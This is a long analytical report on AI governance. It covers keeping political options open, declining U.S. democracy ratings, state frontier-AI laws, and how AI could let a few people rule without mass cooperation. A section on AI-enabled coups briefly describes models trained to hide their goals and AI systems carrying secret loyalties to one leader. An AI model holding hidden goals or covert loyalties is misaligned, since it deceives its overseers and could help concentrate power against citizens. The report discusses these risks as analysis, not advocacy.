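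Waiting is also worthwhile only if the country learns something from it. If all it gains is a better guess, then even with no risk of losing the choice, waiting is better only if that guess will be right more than two times in three. Wiblin pressed Ball on this, saying that the situation keeps changing and may never become clear. He added that a government that passes rules early can see how they work and improve them. In the example, this means the country can learn some of what it needs to know only by committing to something.

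A country can also try to make waiting safer. Suppose q is 40 percent, but reporting rules and trained inspectors would cut it to 10 percent at a cost of 0.5. Waiting would then be worth 6.7, more than committing. The legal scholars Winter and Bullock propose something similar in *Radical Optionality*. They argue that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now but start building the ability to regulate immediately, because building it takes years. They recommend reporting requirements, whistleblower protection, government testing of new models, and legal definitions that regulators can update faster than a legislature can amend a statute. They expect taxpayers to bear most of the cost, with almost no burden on companies.

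This is a good answer to the objection that keeping options open means doing nothing. Its weak point is the flexible powers, one of which Hegseth used to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. Such powers make it less likely that a company will lock in the outcome, but they may make it more likely that an official will. Sunset clauses and review dates might reduce that danger.

### How much direction to give

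Neither Ball nor MacAskill wants to design the final society, and both fear arrangements that people cannot get out of. Ball even has his own short list of things to preserve, whatever the next political order is called: human liberty, agency and property.

MacAskill and Ball disagree about what will happen if nobody guides society's direction. MacAskill thinks society will drift toward whatever markets and rivalry between states produce, and he sees little reason to expect that to be good. Ball is more comfortable with leaving society unguided. He likes Michael Oakeshott and Friedrich Hayek, who described society as having no common goal, and he wants a restrained government so that many people can try different things. He would rely heavily on lawsuits to make companies careful. Anton Leicht objects in *Three Notes on Dean Ball's 'Private AI Governance'* that a developer about to release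 a world-changing system may not worry much about the courts that will exist afterward.

MacAskill wants governments to prepare for the point when AI is automating AI research. He would then slow development down and call an international convention to decide what happens next. That point may not be far off, given how much of Anthropic's research AI already leads. He opposes a pause on training new models now, because less scrupulous companies would catch up and everyone could keep stockpiling chips. He also wants to strengthen citizens against their rulers, and *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) recommends communication tools that authoritarian governments cannot easily censor and AI advisers that help citizens keep power widely distributed.

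The gap between them has narrowed a little. In 2025 Ball called a global pause effectively impossible. By June 2026 he was interested in having the Federal Trade Commission announce that it would not treat a narrow agreement between companies to slow down as a cartel, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*. He was about to lead a policy team at OpenAI, which gives him a stake in light regulation, although he had argued for it long before. He also said that companies will increasingly make their most important decisions before they release a model, when laws triggered by release do not yet apply. This is a problem for his preference for reacting to harms as they emerge, because outsiders may not see them emerging.

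### Who governs while the choice stays open

While a society keeps its options open, someone still commands the army and decides how fast AI companies may go. MacAskill says little in his essay about who that should be. Commenting on a forum copy of the essay, *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, David Mathers complained that it never mentions the concentration of power or wealth.

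MacAskill gave a fuller answer to 80,000 Hours the following month. He wants power to be widely distributed, whereas some people who worry about human extinction want very few actors to control dangerous technology. He thinks any single ruler would probably have mistaken values and little chance of correcting them, because people improve their views by arguing with equals. If governments build superintelligence themselves, he would prefer a coalition of democracies to an American project. He reasons that one democracy might well become authoritarian, but several are unlikely to do so together (Wiblin, 2026, *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*). Each member would also want to ensure that the shared AI could not help another member's leader stage a coup.

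The reasoning about numbers holds only if the members' troubles have separate causes. If AI itself makes authoritarian rule easier, several democracies could fail for the same reason. The coalition might also have to shut down its competitors to stay in control, which some critics called dystopian. MacAskill admitted a "huge tension" between such a project and his wish to distribute power.

A related objection is that delay helps whoever is already powerful. For example, delegates to the convention that MacAskill admires could not agree about the slave trade, so they barred Congress from banning the import of enslaved people before 1808 and prohibited amending that clause until then. This kept the question open, in a sense, but the delay benefited slaveholders and harmed enslaved people. With AI, companies can use a delay to add data centres and customers, and governments can use it to extend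 surveillance. Early advantages also grow in Acemoglu and Robinson's model, so a balance of power that looks acceptable at the start of a waiting period may be gone by the end.

The best reply is that keeping options open can require intervention. If a company or a president is becoming so powerful that citizens will soon be unable to take that power back, anyone who wants to keep options open has to restrain that company or president now. By the same standard, the delegates of 1787 closed an option when they protected the slave trade from amendment. This reply makes the position more useful, because it gives a reason to defend courts, elections and competition between AI suppliers in the meantime, but also less neutral. Somebody has to judge whose power is growing dangerously, and the people they restrain will say that the choice of political future has already gone against them.

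### Whose idea of the best future

Calling a future "near-best" requires ranking futures. MacAskill's definition relies on the probabilities of a highly intelligent and well-informed observer, but it doesn't specify whose values should determine the ranking. A devout traditionalist and a utilitarian could agree on every forecast and still disagree about which societies are viatopias. His condition that better arguments should win has the same difficulty. In the forum discussion, Wei Dai objected that people disagree strongly about which arguments are better, and that most lack the ability or the philosophical tradition to reflect on their values well.

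Mathers asked why people who are bad at describing utopia should be better at describing viatopia. MacAskill's analogy of the adventurers suggests part of an answer, since travellers who disagree about the destination can still agree to climb the hill. Similarly, people who want very different societies can agree that a nuclear war would ruin all of those societies. This answer works well for most of the goods on MacAskill's first list, but much less well for the conditions about values and deliberation.

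MacAskill does not expect everyone to end up with the same values, even after long reflection. He puts more hope in compromise through trade between groups. Suppose one group cares most about preserving life on Earth and another wants to create as many happy lives as possible anywhere in the universe. If the first group looks after the Earth and the second settles other star systems, both may get nearly everything they want. He concedes that trade achieves much less when groups want the same resources for rival purposes, such as when both want to fill the universe with happy lives but disagree about what happiness is. Trade also favours people who have something to offer, as it does among Krier's bargaining agents, so the initial distribution of power matters here too.

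Citizens of a republic can defend keeping the choice open without ranking futures. People who disagree about the best society can still agree that nobody should settle the matter in a way that later citizens could not reverse, which is also a reason to hold regular elections. This defence means giving up MacAskill's hope of a near-best future and aiming only to keep people able to correct their mistakes. It does not determine how much risk a government should accept for faster cures. Citizens and their representatives would have to decide that through ordinary politics, while the decision could still make a difference.

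## Can existing institutions still make decisions about AI in time?

Leaving decisions about AI to ordinary politics makes sense only if ordinary politics still works. Ball relied mostly on his own impression that it does not, but political scientists have tried to measure how far American democracy has declined. Their ratings measure how democratic the country is, not how quickly it can make decisions, and a healthy democracy may spend years debating an AI law that a dictator could issue in an afternoon.

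### The ratings of American democracy

V-Dem, a research project based at the University of Gothenburg, produces the most detailed ratings. It asks experts on each country's politics to score features of the system, such as how hard the government tries to censor the press, usually with five or more experts per feature. It combines the scores into indices that run from 0 to 1. Its liberal democracy index covers elections, individual rights and checks on the executive. On that index the United States fell from 0.75 in 2024 to 0.57 in 2025, and V-Dem ranked it 51st of 179 countries. No other country fell half as far that year. Only 36 of more than 25,000 yearly scores since 1789 followed a steeper one-year fall, and the steepest was in the Netherlands in 1940.

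The experts mainly gave lower scores to limits on the executive, the rule of law and freedom of expression. Pew Research Center's *Multiple indicators show a decline in the health of America's democracy* reports that V-Dem's scores for how well Congress and the courts constrain the president were the lowest in over 100 years. The scores for elections hardly changed, but this is weak reassurance because V-Dem rates elections only in the years when they happen, so the 2025 scores still describe the 2024 election.

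Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political rights and civil liberties, recorded a much smaller fall. It lowered the United States' score by three points to 81 out of 100. The country stayed in the "Free" category, but its drop tied for the largest among the 88 countries there. Freedom House also uses a different method from V-Dem. According to its *Freedom in the World Report 2026* (2026), outside analysts propose the scores, advisers and regional specialists vet them, and all of them agree on the final scores. The two organisations agree on the direction of the change but differ considerably on its size, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on V-Dem's 0.57.

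The most recent figures suggest a partial recovery. Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists, regularly asks colleagues at American universities to rate the country's democracy from 0 to 100. The average fell from 67 in November 2024 to 53 in April 2025, then rose to 60 in July 2026, when 568 people answered. Bright Line Watch's *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026) puts the latest score close to the experts' ratings of Mexico and Poland, and far below the 88 they gave Canada. The experts were seriously divided in the same survey, with 55 percent saying the country had free and fair elections with moderate checks on power and 41 percent saying it had tilted elections with weak checks.

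### Whether the experts are too gloomy

All of these ratings depend on judgement, and the people judging may have become harsher. Little and Meng, in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, looked at facts that need little interpretation, such as whether ruling parties lose elections and whether leaders evade term limits. They found little sign that the world as a whole had become less democratic over the previous decade. They suspect that years of alarming news about democracy have led experts to give countries lower scores, although they accept that leaders may also have found subtler ways to undermine democracy. They don't deny that some countries, such as Hungary, have become less democratic.

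In *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions* (2025), V-Dem researchers Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues tested whether gloom about the world affects experts' judgements about single countries. They asked 334 of the project's experts about democracy in the world and in the country they knew best, and gave about half of them the question about the world first. That half were slightly gloomier about their country, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. Oddly, the same change of order did make them gloomier about local restaurants. The experiment helps V-Dem's case, but only about a fifth of its experts took part, and one survey question is a much weaker influence than years of headlines.

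In *Expert Bias and Democratic Erosion*, Bergeron-Boutin, Carey and other members of Bright Line Watch checked their own expert respondents for bias. Political scientists willing to code for V-Dem gave higher ratings than those who were not, and the experts had consistently rated American democracy about 10 points above the general public. They acknowledge that their checks could not detect a bias shared by the whole profession. In *Measuring Backsliding with Observables*, Skaaning predicted scores on the well-known indices from easily observed features alone and still found backsliding.

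This dispute matters less for the United States than for the world average, because much of what the experts marked down, such as the Supreme Court's ruling on the 2025 tariffs, is on the public record. In November 2026 the President's party lost both houses of Congress, so the country also did well on the test that Little and Meng care about most. V-Dem's founder, Staffan Lindberg, had said beforehand that the midterms would be "a critical test" (V-Dem 2026). The result probably would not change Ball's mind, because he expects elections to be the last part of a republic to fail.

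Public confidence is lower than any of the ratings. Gallup (2026) found in June that 9 percent of Americans had a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in Congress, against 27 percent each for the presidency and the Supreme Court. Relying on AI companies instead would not be a popular alternative, since large technology companies scored 20 percent, a record low. These figures also partly reflect who is in power. Gallup's *Confidence in U.S. Institutions Remains Near All-Time Low* reports that under President Trump, Republicans are 13 points more confident in the country's institutions than Democrats.

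None of these measures shows whether a legislature can pass a good law on time. The worst scores concern a president who acts too freely, which is nearly the opposite of institutions acting too slowly. They support Ball's complaint about improvised executive power and give some reason to worry that a president might ignore or misuse a law on AI. The record of lawmaking on AI is better evidence about speed.

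### Three state laws and the models that overtook them

In a survey of more than 23,000 adults discussed in Fisher's *Assessing Democracy in America before the Midterms* (2026), Americans were generally more positive about democracy in their own communities than nationally. State legislatures have also been far more active on AI than Congress. They took up well over 1,000 AI bills in 2025 and enacted more than 100, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Three of those laws deal directly with frontier AI.

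| Law | Introduced | Signed | Takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2025 | 29 September 2025 | 1 January 2026 for most provisions |
| New York, RAISE Act | 5 March 2025 | 19 December 2025; amendments 27 March 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 24 January 2025, as a bill on lending | 6 July 2026 | 1 January 2027; safety frameworks and audits 1 January 2028 |

California took less than a year from introducing SB 53 to putting it into force. That slightly understates the time, because the work began with SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024 and the governor vetoed. Illinois was quicker than the table suggests. Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois Governor signed Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) describes the original SB 315 as a change to the state's law on predatory loans, so legislators seem to have added the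 AI text after the bill was introduced. The Senate passed it on 21 May 2026, and the governor signed it less than seven weeks later.

AI companies released models faster than states passed laws. OpenAI released GPT-5 while California's legislature was still considering SB 53, and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the day the governor signed it. Claude Fable 5 came out after the final vote in Illinois but before the bill was signed. New York's law takes effect more than a year after Governor Kathy Hochul signed it, and by then companies will have released Mythos, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra.

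Counting models makes the laws look more outdated than they are, because none of them was written for a particular model. New York's original act covered developers of models trained with more than 100 septillion calculations, and training GPT-6 Astra took roughly nine times that many. A duty to publish a safety plan applies to both this year's model and next year's. Legislators can also correct a law quickly when they want to, as New York's legislators did 14 weeks after the act was signed.

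To act quickly, the states mainly gave up stricter requirements for developers. California's SB 1047 would have made developers test their most powerful models before release, and an early version would also have required them to determine that a model had no hazardous capabilities, as Tech Policy Press' *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law* recounts. SB 53, which Wilson Sonsini's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025) calls a "pared-back successor", mostly requires disclosure. In New York, Hochul proposed replacing the entire text of the RAISE Act. Legislative leaders got some of it restored, as Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports, but the amendments narrowed the group of developers it covers and reduced the penalties, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments (S 8828)* (2026).

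Illinois then copied much of the other two states' approach and became the first state to require outside audits of large developers. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), its law also makes developers assess the risks of models they use only inside the company. This partly addresses Ball's point that companies increasingly make their biggest decisions before release. The bill passed the Illinois House unanimously. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) says the three states have created "essentially a national framework", since the big developers operate in all of them. The framework is limited, because a company can publish a safety plan, follow it and still release something dangerous. But each state built on what the last one had done, which suggests that their legislatures are working.

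### Congress and the fight over state law

The Trump administration prefers a single, lighter national rule. On 11 December 2025 the President ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome" national standard. Governor Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act eight days later, and Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) warned that the department might challenge it. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration needs a court or Congress to agree. The Senate had already rejected one attempt in July 2025, when it voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill.

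By early December 2026, members of Congress had made three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, and none had become law. The publication Transformer compared them that month in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up model evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They would also leave stronger state laws in place.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican supporter, would put government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable for unintended harm their models do to outsiders. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would start 18 months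 after it passed, so even if the President signed it in January 2027, they would not apply until the middle of 2028.

Anthropic had been circulating its own bill, which Politico published on 16 October. The Next Web reported that the bill would let the government block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates thought this was too weak. The bill would also have overridden some state laws, and Anthropic said it would rewrite that part because the wording was "not precise enough". Anthropic had already lost business for defending its limits against the government, and it was now drafting restrictions on the government's power over it. This is normal lobbying, but it is a good reason for Congress to have its own experts.

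Any of the three congressional proposals would give the President more power over AI companies. Congress used to be able to protect the heads of some agencies from dismissal, but the Supreme Court struck down such protections in *Trump v. Slaughter*. That is one of several recent rulings that at least three in four of Bright Line Watch's experts see as a threat to democracy. Without those protections, a regulator that can block models would be hard to shield from a president who wanted to punish a company, as Judge Lin found the administration had punished Anthropic. Members of Congress who worry about this have a legitimate reason to take longer.

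### AI in the midterms

Candidates of both parties campaigned on AI in 2026. *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, by the law firm WilmerHale, lists the main topics as job losses, electricity bills that voters blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots. These are mostly everyday harms rather than the catastrophic risks that the state laws address.

The industry had tried to deter politicians from supporting regulation. Leading the Future, a network of political action committees backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, announced that it would oppose Alex Bores, one of the two sponsors of the RAISE Act. OpenAI itself had expressed support for the act, as had Anthropic, according to the encyclopedia article *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. After the election, Transformer judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that the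 industry's campaign groups had done poorly and the groups favouring safety had done well.

The same analysis found that AI did not seem to decide many votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Democrats won by wide margins for other reasons, and groups that backed them would have looked successful whatever they said about AI. The result is therefore weak evidence of what voters want. It may still change what politicians do, because a member of Congress who feared the industry's money has now seen it fail. According to Transformer, strong legislation has become much more likely, though it would still need President Trump's signature.

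### Deadlock, design and missing expertise

A legislature can be slow for several reasons. In a deadlock, many members want a law but others can block it. Delay can also be deliberate. The US Constitution normally requires both chambers and the president to agree before a bill becomes law, and Alexander Hamilton defended the president's veto in *Federalist, no. 73*, arguing that stopping many bad laws was worth losing a few good ones. Finally, legislators may agree that they want a rule and have time to pass it, but not know enough to write it.

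Comparing Congress with the three states helps separate these causes. California, New York and Illinois each have two chambers and a governor with a veto, and all three passed a law. Basic constitutional design therefore cannot fully explain Congress's record, although the Senate's practice of requiring 60 votes for most bills makes Congress slower than the Constitution alone would. Lack of expertise does not fully explain it either. California's legislators knew no more about frontier AI than members of Congress did, but they could draw on a June 2025 report by a state working group of specialists.

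Deadlock explains less of Washington's inaction on AI in 2025 and 2026 than people often assume. Republicans held the presidency and both houses, and the President's declared policy was to keep regulation light, so much of what looks like paralysis was the elected government's choice. Illinois's governor, JB Pritzker, gave a harsher explanation when he signed SB 315, saying that many in Washington were "captive to special interests" that profit from having no rules, as the Springfield Business Journal reported. He may be right about some of them, but a senator who takes the industry's money may also sincerely fear losing to China, and either motive would lead to the same vote. True deadlock is more likely from January 2027, when a Democratic Congress will face a Republican president and will need two thirds of both houses to override a veto.

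Military use of AI is the clearest case of Congress failing to address a question it was able to answer. In February 2026, the day before the Pentagon's deadline for Anthropic, Castro urged Congress to set limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons by statute (*Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute*, 2026). Legislators need some technical knowledge to write a good rule on autonomous weapons, but much less to decide whether the military may use AI to watch Americans on a large scale. They have debated government surveillance for decades.

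### What AI tools could speed up

AI can help most with missing expertise. A legislator's aide could use a model to compare a draft with the hundreds of AI bills in other states, find loopholes, or work out which companies a computing threshold would cover. Some of this already happens. In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre, Brazil, unanimously passed a law on stolen water meters. The Associated Press reported that the councillor who proposed it had ChatGPT write the text and told his colleagues only afterwards. The law was harmless, but the council approved it without knowing that AI had written it. A bill on AI raises a further problem, because the advice would come from a product of the companies the bill is meant to control.

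Use in government agencies is much more common. George and Klaus cite a 2024 Ernst & Young survey in which 64 percent of federal employees, and 51 percent of state and local ones, said they used an AI application daily or several times a week. These figures are old by the standards of AI and don't show whether its use improved anything. In a 2025 survey of Californians by George and Klaus's own institution, only 4 percent said AI had significantly improved their access to public services, and 37 percent did not know.

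Deadlock is harder to relieve. Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine is a tool that helps people in a dispute find statements they can all accept, and a similar tool might help two parties that want a deal but cannot agree on the wording. It would not help when a president does not want the law. Where delay is deliberate, AI could shorten the work at each stage, such as drafting or summarising testimony, without removing the stage. Skipping the second chamber because a model had already checked the bill would defeat that chamber's purpose, which is to represent people who may disagree with the first.

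Some recommendations for using AI safely would also slow its use. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants a human official to formally approve high-stakes decisions after an AI system has explained its recommendation. This is sensible, but the official needs time to read the explanation. Much of the delay in the state laws also came after legislators had finished their work. The RAISE Act will take effect about 22 months after it was introduced, and more than 12 of those months fall after Hochul signed it. A legislature could shorten that delay without AI by choosing an earlier effective date, as California did.

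### What would show that lawmaking has failed

A claim that lawmaking has failed can be refuted only if it comes with a deadline. The next Congress is a fair test because transparency rules and audits have support even from people who disagree about nearly everything else in AI policy, and three states have already written versions of them. If Congress passes nothing of the kind by the end of 2028, despite new majorities and an industry lobby that has just lost, Ball's diagnosis will look much stronger. It would look stronger still if the courts or Congress struck down the state laws without replacing them, or if a president ignored a statute on AI and nobody could make him comply.

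Other outcomes should not count as failure. If Congress debated the MONITOR Act and rejected it because most members thought government approval of new models was too dangerous, Congress would have done its job. A veto that Congress failed to override would be harder to judge, since it might reflect either a considered objection or the kind of stalemate that Ball describes.

The strongest evidence against the claim that institutions are too slow would be a law that changed what a company did. California's SB 53 has been in force since January, so its supporters should soon be able to point to a risk that a developer disclosed and then reduced, or to a penalty for a developer that broke its own published plan. Passing three laws shows that legislatures can still act, but not that they acted in time. Illinois will not require its first audits until 2028, while Anthropic already estimates that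 AI leads a quarter of its research. If AI takes over most of that research during 2027, even a legislature that passed its bill almost unanimously and on schedule could have acted too late.

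## Does AI let a few people rule without the cooperation of the many?

A legislature that acts too late on AI can still correct its mistake if officials and soldiers keep obeying the law. Rulers have always needed soldiers to fight, officials to carry out orders, workers to keep the economy going and taxpayers to pay for it all. Any of these people can refuse. If AI does their work instead, rulers no longer need their cooperation, and threatening to withhold it achieves nothing.

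Some refusals work immediately, as when a soldier will not fire on a crowd. Workers and taxpayers have slower influence, because governments know they cannot go long without their labor and taxes. AI could take over an agency's work, leaving no official to refuse, well before it replaces most workers.

### An order to audit political opponents

In 1972 the White House counsel, John Dean, gave the head of the US tax agency, Johnnie Walters, a list of President Nixon's political opponents to investigate. Walters consulted the Treasury Secretary, who told him to do nothing, and Walters locked the list in a safe. Even if Walters had agreed, he would have needed lawyers to find a pretext, managers to assign the cases and auditors to open them. Any of them could have refused, worked slowly or called a newspaper.

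Refusal of this kind is unreliable. Between 1969 and 1973 the same agency ran a special unit that collected files on political activists, and enough employees cooperated to keep it running. But the more people an order needs, the more likely it is that at least one will refuse. Suppose an unlawful order needs 50 people, and each has a 5 percent chance of refusing, regardless of what the others do. The chance that at least one refuses is about 92 percent. Officials influence one another, so the true figure would be lower. One person might stop the order by leaking it, but refusing alone may not be enough.

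Now suppose 50 copies of one AI model do the work. Given the same order, they will probably all respond the same way, so the chance of a refusal falls to about 5 percent. But a model that reliably refused unlawful orders would protect citizens better than any human agency, because every copy would refuse. The outcome depends on what its designers told it to do when the president's instructions conflict with the law.

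Automating an agency also leaves fewer people to witness abuse. Windows on Theory's *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (2026), a blog post from inside OpenAI, warns that classified work makes government abuse of AI much harder to detect. The public might never have learned of the National Security Agency's mass collection of phone records if Edward Snowden, a contractor there, had not leaked the evidence in 2013.

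### Coups without supporters

In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar apply this reasoning to the seizure of a whole state. They argue that established democracies rarely have coups because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. Someone who commanded machines would not have to persuade anyone to take part. The argument assumes AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as strategy and weapons development and, for some scenarios, robots that can replace soldiers.

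The most visible way AI could let a few people rule without the many is by being openly loyal to one leader. A head of state could insist, as commander-in-chief, that military AI systems follow his orders. In a crisis, officials might deploy the systems before anyone had decided how they should respond to illegal orders. Nobody needs to be planning a coup at that stage, since leaders have ordinary reasons to want obedient staff.

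An AI could also have a secret loyalty, appearing to serve an institution while serving someone else. Researchers have already trained models that hide their goals until they can act on them. Forethought judged in 2025 that such deception was still basic, and that nobody could easily slip a secret loyalty into a prominent model without colleagues noticing. But AI is doing a growing share of Anthropic's research, so fewer people may be in a position to notice, although humans still supervise the work.

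Finally, a few people could have exclusive access to the most capable systems. Companies use new models internally for months before releasing them, and they may never release the ones that are best at hacking or weapons design. If AI research speeds up, a lead of a few months could become an enormous gap in capability. Executives or senior officials might then have far better advice and far more machine labour than the courts, legislators and rivals who are supposed to restrain them.

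These conditions reinforce one another, because someone with exclusive access could use it to create secret loyalties. Making AI do what people intend would not remove the danger, since the AI might do what one person intends. Still, the scenarios are invented, and the argument shows how a coup could happen but not how likely one is. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar think countermeasures could make the risk very low if work on them starts early.

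### Losing leverage while elections continue

Hadshar has since argued that slower changes could be just as dangerous. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi in December 2025, she described a hypothetical America that still holds elections. Small groups in the parties choose the candidates with the help of biased AI systems run by large technology companies. Almost nobody has a job, so candidates compete to offer better state handouts, and voters are content because they are getting richer. Meanwhile, a few oligarchs decide foreign policy, investment and much of what people read.

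Qureshi objected that people who had fought for political rights were unlikely to let anyone take them away. Hadshar also did not expect Americans to lose the vote, but she worried that voting could stop affecting the most important decisions. She accepted that almost everyone would lose from this, including many people who are powerful today, which ought to make resistance easy to organise. Resistance could still fail if events moved too fast, if people couldn't tell ordinary corruption from a permanent shift in power, or if the winners paid off the people best placed to object.

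Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how citizens could lose influence over the state even if nobody seeks power. They argue that citizens influence the state directly by voting and indirectly because it cannot function without them. Governments that rely on taxing wages have a reason to educate people and keep them productive. They cannot mistreat the population too badly if they recruit their police and soldiers from it, and they need human judges and officials to interpret laws. AI could weaken all of these constraints at once.

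A government might see the danger and still replace the people in these roles, because a country that kept them could fall behind one that did not. Politicians might lose control along with everyone else. If they ask AI which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means, they may end up approving decisions that no human really made. Kulveit and colleagues therefore argue that AI might eventually leave no person or group in power.

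The economist Jean-Paul Carvalho focuses more on what the rich would want. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025), he argues that industrial countries built welfare states partly to head off revolution. If production and military strength no longer depended on a large, capable population, elites would have a reason to undo reforms such as public education. Carvalho presents this as an extreme and unlikely case.

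Governments' dependence on their citizens cannot fully explain political rights. Most pensioners in rich countries do little or no paid work, yet politicians court them because they vote. But pensioners live among working people who expect to grow old themselves, and human officials pay their pensions. Nobody has seen a democracy in which almost everyone does little or no paid work.

Gradual accounts are also hard to test, because a society on its way to disempowerment could look prosperous for decades. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. A steep fall in the share of public revenue that comes from work would be one useful sign of disempowerment. Income and payroll taxes, which fall mostly on wages, still supply roughly four fifths of American federal revenue, so the government still needs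 workers.

### Inside an automated government

Bullock and colleagues look more closely at how AI would change government administration, beginning with individual decisions. The US tax agency already uses a crude automated system that concentrates on auditing people who claim a tax credit for low earners, because their returns are simple enough for software. These audits fall disproportionately on Black single mothers. A more capable system could consider people's circumstances and also examine the complicated returns of the rich.

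But nobody can punish an AI system as they would a corrupt official, and a fault in one widely used model could affect many agencies at once. Automated enforcement may also be too strict. Human drivers often roll through a stop sign at an empty junction, and police usually ignore it. Tesla's self-driving software learned from human drivers to do the same, and in 2022 an American regulator had the company recall it. A law that people tolerate because officials enforce it sensibly could become oppressive if machines enforced it every time.

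Bullock and colleagues expect decisions within agencies to move from local offices to central systems, which could treat similar cases alike and share information quickly. But unless designers deliberately spread control of these systems, very few people would make the decisions. In the audit example, one person with authority over the tax system could then do what Dean needed a whole agency to do.

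AI could strengthen or weaken democratic feedback. Legislators often struggle to get agencies to follow their instructions, which AI might carry out more faithfully. That would be an advantage, because officials who refuse orders are not always defending democracy. Many local officials in the American South, for example, used their discretion to obstruct desegregation. But an AI system that proposes policies, ranks them and asks simulated citizens for their views could set the political agenda. Anyone who manipulated it would distort what the government heard from the public.

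Bullock and colleagues also warn of a state too weak to govern, which they call the "absent Leviathan". It could arise if private groups adopted powerful AI faster than governments do. People could use AI to create financial structures too complicated for tax inspectors to follow, or identities that look real but belong to nobody. Billions of AI agents acting for their users could generate more activity than officials can track. Such a government might be unable to collect taxes or stop criminals, and citizens would gain little from its weakness if private groups started coercing them instead.

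Both dangers could appear in the same country. A government might be able to watch every protester but unable to tax the companies whose AI models it uses to do so.

### The comparison with oil

Both Hadshar and Kulveit et al. compare a state funded by AI profits to one funded by oil. A government with oil money needs less from taxpayers, so it has less reason to give them a say, and it can buy the loyalty of soldiers and powerful families. The comparison is useful because there are data on oil states, although political scientists disagree about what the data show.

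In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries from 1971 to 1997 and found that oil exporters were more likely to be authoritarian, and not only in the Middle East. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo replied in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) that such comparisons can mislead, because countries that depend on oil may differ from others in ways unrelated to oil. They followed individual countries over much longer periods, in some cases back to the 19th century, and found that countries generally did not become less democratic as they relied more on resources.

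Jørgen Andersen and Ross re-examined that analysis in *The Big Oil Change* (2014). They found that oil did appear to hold back democracy after about 1980, once many governments had taken over their oil industries from foreign companies. If they are right, oil's effect on democracy depends on whether the money goes straight to the state.

Private companies collect the profits from frontier AI, so a government that relied on taxing them would depend less on its citizens but, unlike an oil monarchy, more on a handful of firms. Carvalho thinks such firms could threaten to cut off AI services to whole countries, much as workers can threaten to strike. The oil comparison would fit better if a government owned the leading AI project.

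Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has stayed one, which is encouraging for countries that have strong institutions before AI becomes a major source of revenue. But even the richest oil monarchy needs people to run its prisons and carry its guns, though it may hire them from abroad. Advanced AI could replace those people too, so evidence from oil may understate the danger.

### Facial recognition and protest in China

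*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) provides better evidence on AI itself. It examines whether facial recognition helps Chinese authorities control protest. The researchers matched 9,267 episodes of unrest, taken from news reports between 2014 and 2020, with government purchases of AI. Police and other security agencies bought more facial recognition in the quarter after unrest in their area.

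To find out whether the technology worked, the researchers used the weather, which affects how likely people are to protest and varies by chance from place to place. Simply comparing places with and without the technology would have been misleading, because agencies buy it where they expect trouble. When the weather made protest more likely, unrest rose less in areas with more police AI. A one-standard-deviation increase in the stock of AI (a typical difference between areas) cut the effect of the weather by about a quarter, or by about half where agencies had also bought surveillance cameras.

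AI bought by hospitals, schools and other public bodies had no such effect, which makes it less likely that the result arose because well-run areas had both more technology and less protest. But only the weather varied by chance, not which police forces had AI. The main estimate is also fairly imprecise, though accounting for local population makes it more precise.

The result most relevant to the question of refusal is that, a year after buying facial recognition, police departments hired fewer people, and a larger share of the recruits did desk work instead of patrols. The technology seems to have replaced some officers. Companies that won these contracts also went on to produce more commercial software, so the contracts did not hold back the wider industry. Beraja and colleagues caution that China's political stability does not rest mainly on AI.

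The study shows that AI can make protest less effective in a country where courts do little to restrain the police. It does not show that a democracy would use AI in the same way, or that police officers became less able to refuse orders. The data also end in 2020, before today's language models, which can interpret camera footage rather than only match faces.

### The price of watching everyone

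American agencies already hold more information than their staff can read. Complex Systems' *Cheap cognition and the end of practical obscurity, with Garrison Lovely* gives the example of FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crime unit, which receives about 4 million reports of suspicious transactions a year and reads almost none. Immigration agents search that database about a million times a year. People have some privacy because nobody has time to read all this information, but AI could read it.

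In *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* (March 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel estimated the cost of watching the whole country. He assumed 100 million cameras, one image from each every ten seconds, and 1,000 tokens (the small units in which models process data) per image. At 10 cents per million tokens, a model could process every image for about $30 billion a year. Patel expects the price of a given level of ability to fall tenfold each year, which would reduce the annual cost to $300 million by 2028.

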